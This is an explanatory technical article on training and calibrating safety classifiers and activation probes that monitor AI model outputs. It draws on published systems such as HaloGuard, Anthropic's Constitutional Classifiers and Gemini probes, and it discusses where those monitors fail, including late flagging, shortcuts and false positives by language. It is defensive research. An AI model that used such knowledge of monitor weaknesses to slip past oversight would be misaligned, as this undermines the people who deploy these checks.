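Astroware gives the generator a real message to imitate, called a style anchor. For each new example, the program looks up a message on a similar subject in collections of real prompts and prompts from the training portions of public benchmark datasets. The generator copies the message's length, tone and vocabulary but writes new content. To keep the collections from introducing a bias of their own, the program chooses the source before the message, so the style of every example doesn't come from one very large source. It also requests more short texts than it needs, because language models tend to write more than requested.

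Translation can undo this work because models often turn slang into polished prose. Astroware therefore has the translating model describe the original's tone and formality before writing a translation that keeps them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives no separate figure for the effect of style anchors, but Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), of the company Billennium, measure something similar in *Baszta*. They built a Polish classifier for five categories, including crime and self-harm. Their main test has 520 Polish prompts written as commands, such as "Devise a strategy…", but most of their training texts were statements. To add commands, they had an OpenAI model write 340 about crime and 272 about sexual content. For self-harm, the provider's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests, so they assembled 200 commands from lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts.

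The most striking figure in *Baszta* is nearly meaningless. After the team added the commands about crime, F1 for that category was 0.985, compared with 0.675 for their simplest version. But 505 of the 520 test prompts count as crime, so a program that flags everything also scores 0.985:

F1 = 2 × 505 ÷ (505 + 520) = 0.985

An earlier version of the classifier, trained without the new crime commands, reached exactly the same score.

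The team's other comparisons are more useful. Removing all the synthetic texts, about 5% of the training set, reduced the average F1 over the five categories from 63.3% to 47.2%. Removing only the synthetic texts about crime lowered it by 4.6 points. The average is unstable because one category has just four positive prompts in the test. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of style, because around 40% of the self-harm examples were synthetic and removing them left the classifier with far fewer self-harm examples overall. A fairer test would replace the commands with the same number of generated statements.

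Górski and colleagues also tested harmful requests framed as role-play or fiction, taken from a different collection of prompts. Their classifier's F1 was 1.9 points lower on these than on plain requests, while the F1 of Sójka, an existing Polish classifier, was 8.7 points lower. This fits their explanation that the commands helped, but the two classifiers differ in many other ways, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

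For the health rule, style matters more in the user's question than in the reply. In real use a person writes the question, so generated questions should have typing errors, missing context and abrupt wording. A language model writes the reply in real use too, so the classifier will see polished text there. Generated replies should still match the style of the company's own assistant, which might write four paragraphs with headings where the generator writes one sentence. Allowed replies from the assistant's records would be good examples for the generator to imitate.

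### Measuring coverage

A company that has listed the kinds of content its policy describes can start by counting the examples of each. This shows which kinds have no examples, but not which cases are missing from the list.

Mazza and Levi checked how well their list of values covered a set of test texts. A language model rated how relevant each value was to each text on a scale from 0 to 1, and a text counted as covered if at least one value scored above 0.5. The researchers varied the number of values and repeated each experiment five times with a different random selection. Coverage rose significantly with more values. The trained classifier's accuracy rose roughly logarithmically, so going from 10 values to 20 helped about as much as going from 20 to 40. They concluded that a moderate number of well-chosen values captures most of a task.

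The accuracy result is good evidence that a wider list helps. The coverage figure is harder to trust, partly because it can rise by accident. If the model wrongly gives an unrelated value a score above 0.5 only 1% of the time, a text that none of 10 values describes has about a 10% chance of counting as covered. With 100 values, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Vague values can also raise coverage, since "the reply mentions a medicine" is relevant to a large share of all health replies.

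The measure is also based only on the list, not on the examples written from it. "Approval of the user's own plan" might count as covering a test text even if the generator wrote the same approving sentence every time, or if all the examples that passed checking were allowed ones. The measure does not account for combinations of values. It can only find gaps that the test texts reveal, so if the test set has no question about a child, a training set with no examples about children can still score 100%.

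Another option is to measure how different the examples are from one another, which *Verbalized Sampling* does by comparing their embeddings. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of texts, so identical texts score 0. This is a quick way to detect mode collapse, but it doesn't measure coverage, because adding replies about train times would raise the score without teaching the classifier anything new about health advice.

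The company can also estimate how likely its generator is to produce a new kind of reply. Suppose that someone sorts 200 replies from one prompt into kinds by hand, and 14 of the kinds contain only one reply. By the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next reply belongs to a new kind is about 14 ÷ 200, or 7%. If hardly any kind appears only once, generating more replies from that prompt wastes money, and the company should change the prompt or extend its list. The estimate doesn't cover kinds that the generator never writes, so it helps to sort replies from a staff trial of the assistant in the same way and add any kinds that the training set lacks.

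## Near misses and the shortcuts a classifier can learn

A classifier can still learn the wrong rule from a varied training set. Suppose the company with the health rule has generated 500 violating replies and 500 allowed ones, covering dozens of illnesses, several tones and patients of every age. By accident, every violating reply names a medicine and no allowed reply does. A classifier can then get all 1,000 right by looking for medicine names, without learning anything about advice.

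Further training on the same examples won't fix this, because the classifier already labels them all correctly. But in use it will flag "Metformin lowers blood sugar" and let through "In your place I'd give it another week." A test set from the same generator probably wouldn't reveal the problem, since the names of medicines would predict the labels there too.

### How near misses break a shortcut

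The company can discourage this shortcut with near misses, which are allowed replies that closely resemble forbidden ones. In this example, they would be replies that give facts about medicines. The table shows how many labels a classifier would get right in each of three training sets of 1,000 replies just by checking for medicine names.

| Training set | Violating, with a medicine | Violating, without | Allowed, with a medicine | Allowed, without | Correct |
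|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 100% |
| Near misses added | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 75% |
| Violations without medicines also added | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

Near misses alone solve only part of the problem. In the second row, some replies that mention a medicine are allowed, but so are all the replies that don't. The classifier could learn to allow any reply that doesn't mention a medicine, and it would still miss the advice to wait another week. In the third row, looking for medicines works no better than chance, so the classifier has to learn some other difference between violating and allowed replies.

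The company could find this particular cue by counting words under each label. Other cues are harder to spot, such as the length of a reply or a slightly bossier tone. Writing the examples in pairs deals with many cues at once, including some that nobody has noticed. If each violating reply has an allowed twin with the same medicine, length and tone, none of these predicts the label. Some pairs for the draft health policy might be:

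| Violating | Allowed twin |
|---|---|
| "Stop the tablets for three days and see how you feel." | "The drug stays in the blood for three days after a person stops the tablets." |
| "In your place I'd give it another week." | "A cough often lasts another week after a cold." |
| "Most doctors would tell you to halve it." | "So your doctor has told you to halve it." |
| "Give your daughter half a tablet." | "Give the dog half a tablet." |

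### Where the method comes from

Researchers call such rewritten texts counterfactual data, because each is what the original might have looked like if its label had been different. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people 65 cents per review to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, without unnecessary changes. They then trained several models, including BERT, an early language model from Google, and a simple model that gives each word a weight. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each model classified correctly.

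| Training reviews | Word model, original reviews | Word model, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

After training on originals alone, the word model did no better than guessing on the revised reviews. It had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. People revising a review had no reason to change those words, so the words appeared under both labels in the combined set and no longer predicted the label. Doubling the number of original reviews hardly helped, which shows that the gain came from the revisions and not just from more data.

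Both models did slightly worse on original reviews when trained on the combined set than when trained on the same number of originals. With only originals to learn from, BERT lost much less accuracy on revised reviews than the word model did, perhaps because it had been pretrained on so much other text. Today's classifiers usually start from far larger language models, so they may gain less from pairs than the word model did.

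Another of the experiments is relevant to any classifier that reads a question along with a reply. The task was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the second sentence should do no better than always choosing the most common answer, which is right about 35% of the time. After training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, such a model was right 60% of the time, because the wording of the second sentence often revealed the answer. When Kaushik and colleagues replaced most of the pairs with revised ones, in which the same sentence could appear with different answers, its score fell to 44%.

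The health classifier could make the same mistake by classifying the user's question instead of the reply. If "Can I stop my tablets?" always comes with a violating reply in the training data, the classifier can predict the label from the question alone. Each question should appear with at least one violating reply and one allowed reply.

The same idea works for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers alter test examples slightly, usually in ways that reversed the right answer. They call each group of altered examples a contrast set. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the altered versions. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the altered reviews weren't much harder to understand.

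Contrast sets also allow a stricter score, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. BERT scored 77.8% on the film reviews by this measure. If both replies in each pair mention the same medicine, a health classifier that only looks for medicines would get one reply right per pair, so its accuracy would be 50% but its stricter score would be zero. Gardner and colleagues warn that a good result proves less than a bad one, because nobody can write every close variant of a text.

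They also recommended that experts write the changes by hand, arguing that a program that can reliably move a text across the boundary usually must already be able to do the classification task. Language models can now write such pairs in bulk, but their argument is still a good reason to check the labels.

### HaloGuard's allowed twins

Astroware paired forbidden content with allowed content throughout the training data for its input classifier. For every forbidden subcategory, *HaloGuard 1.0* describes one allowed twin that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but gives the user a legitimate purpose. Each twin takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, statistics, journalism or the origin of a word. For example, if the forbidden prompt asks how to commit arson, its twin might ask how investigators recognise it.

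The description of each twin names four to six real laws, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents, which gives the generator something concrete to write about. Astroware checked these references with a search tool and corrected the roughly 3% that were wrong. The generator writes a forbidden prompt and its twin together, in the style of the same real message. The software that assembles the data reports an error if a subcategory has no twin. The pool contains about 156,000 allowed twins.

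These twins match their counterparts less closely than the revised film reviews do, because they are new prompts rather than small edits. That makes them more like messages people would send, but it also makes new shortcuts more likely. For example, if most twins mention a law or a historical event, the classifier could learn to treat such mentions as a sign that a prompt is allowed.

Even careful edits leave traces that a classifier can detect. BERT could tell revised film reviews from originals 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This did little harm because both sets included positive and negative reviews. Astroware's twins, however, are always allowed, so any pattern the generator repeats in them predicts the label. The company with the health rule could reduce this risk by editing in both directions, adding advice to some allowed replies and removing it from some violating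 ones.

It would also need to change what the pairs reverse. Astroware's twins reverse the user's intent, but the health rule applies to replies. A user may ask about their tablets for an innocent reason, and the assistant can still break the rule by telling them to stop. The twins should therefore differ in whether the reply tells the user what to do.

Nobody outside Astroware can tell how much the pairs helped, because *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no experiment in which the developers retrained the classifier without the twins or with unpaired allowed prompts in their place. Astroware also has a commercial interest in the method looking good. It gives the classifier away but sells guard models and guardrail work to companies and governments, according to Astroware's *Constitutional AI Research Lab*.

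A small company could run the missing experiment itself. It would train one classifier on 500 violating replies and their 500 twins, and another on the same violating replies and 500 unpaired allowed ones. Testing both on replies from its own assistant would show whether the pairs are worth the extra work for its rule.

### False positives near the boundary and on ordinary messages

Near misses don't prevent every kind of false positive. *HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds. A boundary false positive is an allowed text, such as "Ibuprofen can irritate an empty stomach," that the classifier flags because it closely resembles a forbidden one. A baseline false positive is an ordinary text that the classifier flags even though it isn't close to anything forbidden. For example, a classifier might flag "You should change trains at Crewe" because of "you should".

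Astroware uses separate data for each:

| Type of training text | Number | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 440,545 | 35% | Teaches what to flag |
| Allowed, close to a forbidden category | 602,769 | 48% | Reduces boundary false positives |
| Allowed, ordinary | 216,137 | 17% | Reduces baseline false positives |

The near-boundary texts include the twins and other legitimate uses of sensitive subjects. For the ordinary texts, Astroware directs the generator towards everyday prompts that contain suspicious-looking words or formats, such as harmless role-play.

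If a company's allowed examples were all near misses, the classifier would be trained as if every normal conversation were about illness. For its English data, Astroware aimed for 30% forbidden texts, 40% near misses and 30% ordinary texts. The paper doesn't compare this mix with others, so it is a starting point at best.

Astroware also writes that earlier classifiers, including Anthropic's, failed to separate the two kinds of false positive and used a single pool of harmless data. This is slightly unfair, because Anthropic's published allowed list already includes both ordinary chemistry and everyday requests.

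### Why every format, style and language needs both labels

A shortcut doesn't have to involve the subject of a text. Suppose the company reformats 100 of its 500 violating replies as tables, to add variety, but only 10 of its 500 allowed ones. The effect on the label follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that a table is violating = overall odds × (share of violating replies that are tables ÷ share of allowed replies that are tables)

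If a training set has equal numbers of unwanted and allowed examples, and tables appear in 20% of the unwanted ones and 2% of the allowed ones, then an example with a table is 10 times as likely to be unwanted as allowed. A classifier that flags every example with a table would be right about 91% of them. Including a few allowed examples with tables is therefore not enough to prevent this shortcut. Tables stop predicting the label only if they are equally common under both labels, and the same applies to role-play, slang, spelling mistakes or any other style.

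Some evidence for this comes from *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and to behave consistently when the format of a request changed. Without the consistency training, the models' sensitivity to formatting rose by nearly 300%. They weren't classifiers, but they also used a text's format as a cue to its content.

Phrases that signal caution can become shortcuts too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine classifiers from six families and found that reliance on refusal wording was widespread, though much stronger in some than others. In the health data, "I can't give medical advice" might appear only in allowed replies. The classifier could then miss a reply such as "I can't give medical advice, but I'd stop the tablets," so the training set needs violations that begin with a disclaimer.

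In Astroware's early tests, harmful prompts were much more likely to get past the classifier after translation. An early design added translations of only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete certainty.

The remedy was to translate each harmful prompt together with its allowed twin. But when harmless translations grew to about two-thirds of the data, they caused the opposite problem, and the classifier began to miss more harmful prompts in English. Astroware then limited the number of examples per language in each subcategory.

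The results are still uneven. The table shows the false-positive rates that *HaloGuard 1.0* reports for its two models, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights, and the share of each language group's training texts that were harmful.

| Language group | False positives, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Harmful share of training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 45.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 25.4% |
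| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| European, Turkish, Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% | 26.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 30.1% |

Results for Chinese, Japanese and Korean are now about as good as for English, so the original shortcut seems to be mostly gone for those languages. (They look worse in Astroware's own discussion because it compares them with a 4.3% rate from separate English benchmarks.) But the smaller model still flags around two-thirds of harmless prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups.

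Astroware says this is because these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful training texts, but in its own figures the shares are even smaller for Chinese, Arabic-script and European languages. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a classifier miss harmful prompts than flag harmless ones. Whatever the cause, including examples of both labels in every language didn't solve the problem by itself. A company that offers its health assistant in Hindi or Thai should measure false positives in each language before relying on the classifier.

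### Keeping the text and changing the question

Mistral built a different kind of pair for Shieldstral, its classifier that reads a policy as a yes-or-no question. In the method that *Shieldstral* describes, a language model receives a harmless text, a target category and a similar category to avoid. It rewrites the text to fit the target but not the similar category, and writes a question about each. With the health rule's categories, one set might look like this:

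| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmless text | "Metformin lowers blood sugar." |
| Rewritten text | "Skip tonight's metformin if your blood sugar is low." |
| Question about the target category | "Does this reply tell the user to change how they take a medicine?" (yes) |
| Question about the similar category | "Does this reply tell the user whether to see a doctor?" (no) |

The rewritten text appears in training with both questions, so a classifier that recognises only health advice in general would answer "yes" to both and get one wrong. Astroware's pairs change the text so that the label changes, while Mistral's keep the text and change the question.

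A classifier trained for one policy doesn't take a question as input, so it can't use these pairs directly. It can still learn from texts that break a neighbouring rule but not its own. For the health rule, these would include financial advice.

Mistral's generated data helped the classifier find far more violations, but also made it answer "yes" too often. The table shows results on a development test of narrow categories. The last column shows the share of cases that should have got a "no" but got a "yes", estimated from the published accuracy and recall.

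| Training | Precision | Recall | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8% | 46.0% | About 10% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | About 50% |
| Blend of models | 92.0% | 85.7% | About 13% |

This is surprising, since the pairs were supposed to teach the classifier to tell similar categories apart. One possible reason is an imbalance in the generated data. A text that fits a narrow category also fits the broader categories above it, and Mistral added a "yes" question for each of those. Each rewritten text could therefore have several "yes" answers but only one "no". The classifier may have partly learned another shortcut, that the answer is usually "yes" for text in the generator's style.

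Mistral fixed most of the problem by blending the weights of three models: this classifier, the one trained only on public data, and a general-purpose model. The blend also recovered most of a small loss on a public benchmark, where F1 had dropped from 88.5% to 87.1%. Raising the threshold might also have removed some of the wrong "yes" answers. All the generated data was added at once, so we can't tell from this experiment what the "no" questions contributed.

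### When near misses add noise

Anthropic found that examples close to the boundary can make training data worse. It used a language model to generate training examples of attempts to get around its safeguards. To balance these, it could add nearly as many harmless conversations about the same dangerous topics, such as ones asking whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two kinds generally made up less than 2% of the training set.

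Data from automated attacks had improved an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. But when Anthropic built its chemical-weapons classifiers, it found in preliminary experiments that the "benign" examples in this set were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the data noisier, so it left out all of it, including the attacks. The paper gives no figures for the effect.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Astroware's approach. A classifier should be able to learn that the question about international law is clearly allowed. But the generator drew some of its topics from a list of harmful ones and wrote whole conversations about them, so some conversations may have included harmful content while keeping their "benign" label. Astroware has a separate check that rejects or rewrites allowed prompts that drift into usable instructions. By then Anthropic had also added a detailed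 list of allowed content to its constitution, which made these extra harmless examples less necessary.

Wrong labels do more damage near the boundary because there are fewer similar examples to outweigh them. Ten wrong labels among 500 plain facts about the body affect only 2% of those examples, but ten among 40 replies about what "many people find" helpful affect a quarter. If the labels on those 40 replies are split evenly, the best the classifier can do is score them all near 0.5, so a small change in the threshold could flag all of them or none.

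The company's staff have already decided that "Many people find that a warm bath helps" breaks the rule only when the user has described a complaint. The sentence is therefore allowed after a general question about baths and forbidden after "My back is killing me." Near misses of this kind are useful if the classifier's input includes the user's message. If the input is only the reply, the two examples are identical texts with opposite labels, and the company should leave both out.

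For the remaining near misses, the company can repeat the labelling trial it ran on the draft policy, this time with pairs. If people agree with each other and with the intended labels on one kind of near miss, the company can generate more of that kind. For the other kinds, it can clarify the policy before generating more.

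## Training the classifier and setting its threshold

Once the labelled examples are ready, the company has to choose a model to train on them and decide how that model will produce a score.

### Three forms a classifier can take

The first option is to teach a language model to write the label. The model reads a template that contains the assistant's reply and ends with something like "This reply is". Training then makes the right next token, "violating" or "allowed", more probable. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a classifier of this form, trained with the ordinary loss for language models:

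loss = −Σ log *p*(label token | text and earlier label tokens)

The loss is 0.11 when the model assigns the right label a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it assigns a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. The application can use the probability of "violating" as the score.

The second option is to add a scoring layer, also called a value head. Before picking its next word, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. The scoring layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

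A probe does similar arithmetic on the assistant's activations, the numbers its model computes while reading the question and writing the reply. Because the assistant computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Training changes only the probe's weights. But the company needs access to the activations, which it usually doesn't have if it rents the assistant from a vendor, and it has to train a new probe whenever it changes the assistant's model.

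When Anthropic built its chemical-weapons classifiers, label tokens did better than scoring layers for both the input and the output classifier, with a larger gap for the input classifier. Anthropic suggests this is because predicting a label resembles what the model learned in its original training, a scoring layer adds new weights that can overfit, and the template restates the task. It didn't test these explanations separately. It still chose a scoring layer for the output classifier because this made it simpler to score a reply after every token.

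The ranking may not hold for every model. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained several classifiers on the same 127,465 examples. An encoder (a model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't write) with scoring layers and 395 million weights reached an average F1 of 82.9. A Llama model three times that size, trained to write labels, reached 81.4. The encoder is also newer, so the scoring layers may not explain its higher score. Na's more controlled comparison used a single Llama model, which scored no better when it wrote out its reasoning before the label (81.35) than when it didn't (81.42).

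An encoder is a good choice if the company can wait for the complete reply. To check a reply as it appears on the screen, an encoder would have to reread the whole text at every step.

### Scoring a reply while the assistant writes it

Anthropic's output classifier produces a score after each token, and the application stops the reply when a score passes the threshold. The training examples have only one label each, for the whole text. Anthropic therefore trains every score to predict that final label:

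loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ᵢ), summed over all tokens *i*

Here *y* is 1 if the whole reply is violating and 0 if it is allowed, and *p*ᵢ is the score after *i* tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log *p*ᵢ for a violating reply and −log(1 − *p*ᵢ) for an allowed one. The next-token loss measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text. Including it helps to prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

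Suppose the assistant writes "Metformin lowers blood sugar, so double tonight's dose." The classifier's scores might stay near 0.05 until "so", jump to 0.85 at "double" and fall to 0.60 by the end. With a threshold of 0.8, the application cuts the reply off at "double", so the later drop makes no difference.

To match this, Anthropic gradually replaces each score in the loss with the highest score so far:

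*p*ᵢ = (1 − ω) × *s*ᵢ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ)

The scoring layer's output for token *i* is *s*ᵢ, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal.

A classifier can flag a violating reply too late. Anthropic cut its flagged test outputs at the point where the classifier would have stopped them, and had a language model check what remained. In 1.17% of the attack attempts, the text before the cut was already harmful. A classifier for the health rule might do worse on this measure, because a violation can be as short as "Stop the tablets".

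Another solution is to label individual tokens. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to find the token where a reply becomes unsafe. The developers take the opening of a reply up to some token, generate several continuations, and have a classifier judge each result. If more than 85% are unsafe, and a judge model agrees that the text is unsafe at that point, that token and all later ones get the unsafe label. The judge is necessary because a language model can continue a harmless opening in harmful ways. For example, most continuations of "Metformin lowers blood sugar, so" could easily contain advice, even though the opening contains none.

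### Which model to start from

Language model developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Anthropic trained classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same data and settings for each. One was the base model, one had been trained further to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one had been trained further only to be helpful. The base model produced the best input and output classifiers.

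Anthropic's explanation is that the earlier training affects what a model classifies as harmful. A model trained to be harmless may classify any discussion of explosives as harmful, while this policy covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic thinks the helpful-only version did worse for similar reasons.

The opposite bias could affect the health rule, since an ordinary assistant probably treats "Rest and drink plenty of water" as harmless. However, Anthropic had far more than 1,000 examples, and with only 1,000, a model that already follows instructions might learn the task faster than a base model. The company can easily train both and compare them.

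### How many examples and how large a model

Mazza and Levi trained on 1,000 examples per task, and Astroware trained on about 1.26 million texts. One narrow rule in one language needs far fewer examples than Astroware's broad policy, but neither team published a test of how many are enough.

Mazza and Levi trained their Qwen models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, full training adjusts 25 million weights. LoRA with a rank of 8, the setting for their 14B model, adjusts only 80,000:

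8 × (5,000 + 5,000) = 80,000

They trained models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Going from 3 to 14 billion weights raised accuracy on the human-labelled texts by only one percentage point for the repetition rule, but by five for privacy and six for health advice. Six points is only 12 of the 200 health texts, but accuracy on research plans also rose by five points, so the benefit of size is probably real.

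Anthropic trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that larger ones consistently caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. In Astroware's main results, moving from 0.8 to 4 billion weights cut the share of harmful prompts missed from 9.5% to 7.7%, but false positives rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.7%. The paper's abstract instead gives the larger model a false-positive rate of 3.5% and says the extra capacity improved precision. These figures conflict, so it's unclear whether the larger model produces fewer false positives.

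Training is fairly cheap. Astroware's runs took 8 hours for the small model and 31 for the large one, each on two high-end graphics processors. Even at $5 an hour per processor, the longer run would cost about $310. The cost of running the larger model on every message matters much more.

Astroware aimed for 35% forbidden texts, 47% near misses and 18% ordinary texts across all languages, but ordinary texts made up only 8% of the English examples and 29% of those in the European group. A company with 500 allowed replies could match the overall ratio of near misses to ordinary texts by using about 360 near misses and 140 ordinary replies.

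The balance between labels also affects what the scores mean. Suppose half the training examples are violating, and the classifier has learned to give a score of 0.8 to replies that are violating 80% of the time in that mix. If only 1% of the assistant's real replies break the rule, Bayes' rule gives much lower odds:

odds in use = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.04

A reply that scores 0.8 would then have only about a 4% chance of being a violation, so the company can't choose a threshold by treating the scores as probabilities.

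### Setting the threshold

Instead, the company runs the finished classifier on labelled replies that it kept out of training and counts the errors at different thresholds. Suppose it has 1,000 allowed replies and 200 violating ones:

| Threshold | Allowed replies flagged | False-positive rate | Violating replies flagged | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 6% | 190 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2% | 176 | 88% |
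| 0.8 | 4 | 0.4% | 140 | 70% |

If the company will accept a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, it has to choose a threshold of 0.8 and miss 60 of the 200 violations. It should also try the values in between, since 0.75 might stay within the limit and catch a few more violations.

With only 4 false positives in 1,000 allowed replies, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1%, so the classifier may well exceed the limit in use. If the company tested 20,000 allowed replies and found 80 false positives, the range would narrow to about 0.3% to 0.5%. Allowed replies are easy to collect from the assistant's records, although someone has to remove the violations among them. After choosing the threshold, the company should measure the error rates again on new replies, because the threshold looks slightly better than it is on the replies used to choose it.

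A fixed limit on false alarms ignores how serious missed violations are. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates. They gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated messages.

The health company could weigh its errors in a similar way. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 replies break the rule. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 18 more violations and adds about 158 false alarms, or roughly 9 for each extra violation. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches 7 more and adds 396 false alarms, or about 57 for each one. If the company would tolerate up to 20 false alarms to stop one piece of health advice, it should choose 0.5.

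Anthropic used fixed limits for its 2025 system. It tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits:

| Test texts | Highest false-positive rate allowed |
|---|---|
| WildChat conversations with several turns | 0.5% more than without classifiers |
| WildChat conversations with one turn | 5% |
| OR-Bench | 5% more than without classifiers |

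WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench tests whether models refuse too often. The limits applied to the whole system because false positives from two classifiers add up. If each one wrongly blocks a different 0.4% of conversations, together they wrongly block 0.8%.

A classifier with a low average false positive rate can still have a high rate on one subject. The same classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26% of those from GPQA, which contains much harder science questions. A health classifier that rarely flags replies about train times could flag a quarter of detailed answers about drug interactions. The company should set a separate limit for replies about medicines.

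Astroware gives each of its classifier's labels a separate threshold. It sets these to catch more violations on high-risk subjects and to control false positives more strictly on subjects with many legitimate uses. The health company could do something similar if it trained its classifier to name the category of each violation. It might choose a low threshold for advice about changing medicines and a high one for advice about sleep. False positives add up here too, so five categories that each wrongly flag a different 0.2% of replies would reach a total limit of 1%.

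Thresholds are also less useful when scores bunch near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues found this with models that reason first, and Na reports the same problem. The encoder caught far more violations at a strict false-positive limit than a model that wrote out its reasoning.

### Checking flagged messages a second time

A second classifier can make a low threshold practical. In the example above, a threshold of 0.3 flags 190 of the 200 violating replies and 60 of the 1,000 allowed ones. Suppose a slower, more accurate model then checks only these 250 replies and classifies 95% of them correctly. It would confirm about 180 violations and wrongly block 3 allowed replies. Together, the two classifiers would catch 90% of violations with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while the first classifier alone at a threshold of 0.8 catches 70% with a rate of 0.4%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because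 replies that fool the first classifier tend to be hard for the second one too.

Anthropic used this kind of two-stage check in Constitutional Classifiers++, a system it presented in January 2026. The company developed the system in three steps.

Anthropic first switched to a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, which it calls an exchange classifier. It found that its existing input classifier could do this job without special training.

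Next, it added a smaller classifier to screen all traffic. This costs about a third as much to run as the larger one and passes on around 10% of exchanges. The cost, compared with running the larger classifier on everything, is therefore:

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. Anthropic measured a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with its first exchange classifier, but a newer model and more efficient software produced a threefold reduction by themselves.

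Finally, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a probe. It estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs around 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

### How the probe learns from whole-conversation labels

Anthropic changed the loss to train this probe. In the 2025 loss, every token of a violating reply counts equally, including those in a harmless opening. If "Metformin lowers blood sugar" begins one violating reply and one allowed reply, the classifier's loss is lowest when it scores that opening 0.5, although the opening contains no advice.

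The new loss gives most of the weight to the places where the probe already suspects a violation:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, score at *t*), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(*z*/τ)

Here *z*ₜ is the logit, which the probe converts into a score. A logit of −3 corresponds to a score of about 0.05, and a logit of 3 to about 0.95. τ controls how much more weight high logits get, and Anthropic set it to 1. If a violating reply has logits of −3, −3 and 3 at three points, the last point gets 99.5% of the weight, so the loss barely penalises the low scores at the start. In an allowed reply with the same logits, nearly all the weight falls on the high score, which is a false alarm.

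Anthropic also averages the logits over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger a flag. Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best, better than the loss from 2025. Anthropic trained the probe on about a quarter of the available examples, and adding more didn't help.

The probe did almost as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 on around 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. Anthropic chose the weights for each combination on the same test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

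Work by Kramár and colleagues also supports the use of probes. They used them on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below one threshold, flags it if the score is above a second, higher threshold, and sends anything in between to a language model. Calling the language model for about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than calling it for every prompt, at around a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. They also found that older probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where averaging across tokens can hide a few harmful words. Using the highest-scoring token instead helped.

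*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) improved probes by adding a 29-token classification instruction after the user's text and reading the activations at the end of the instruction. For some models, the probes caught more malicious inputs at low false-positive rates when the instruction named the real categories, "malicious" and "benign", instead of using placeholders.

### What the finished system costs and catches

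In Anthropic's final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final logit combines both:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

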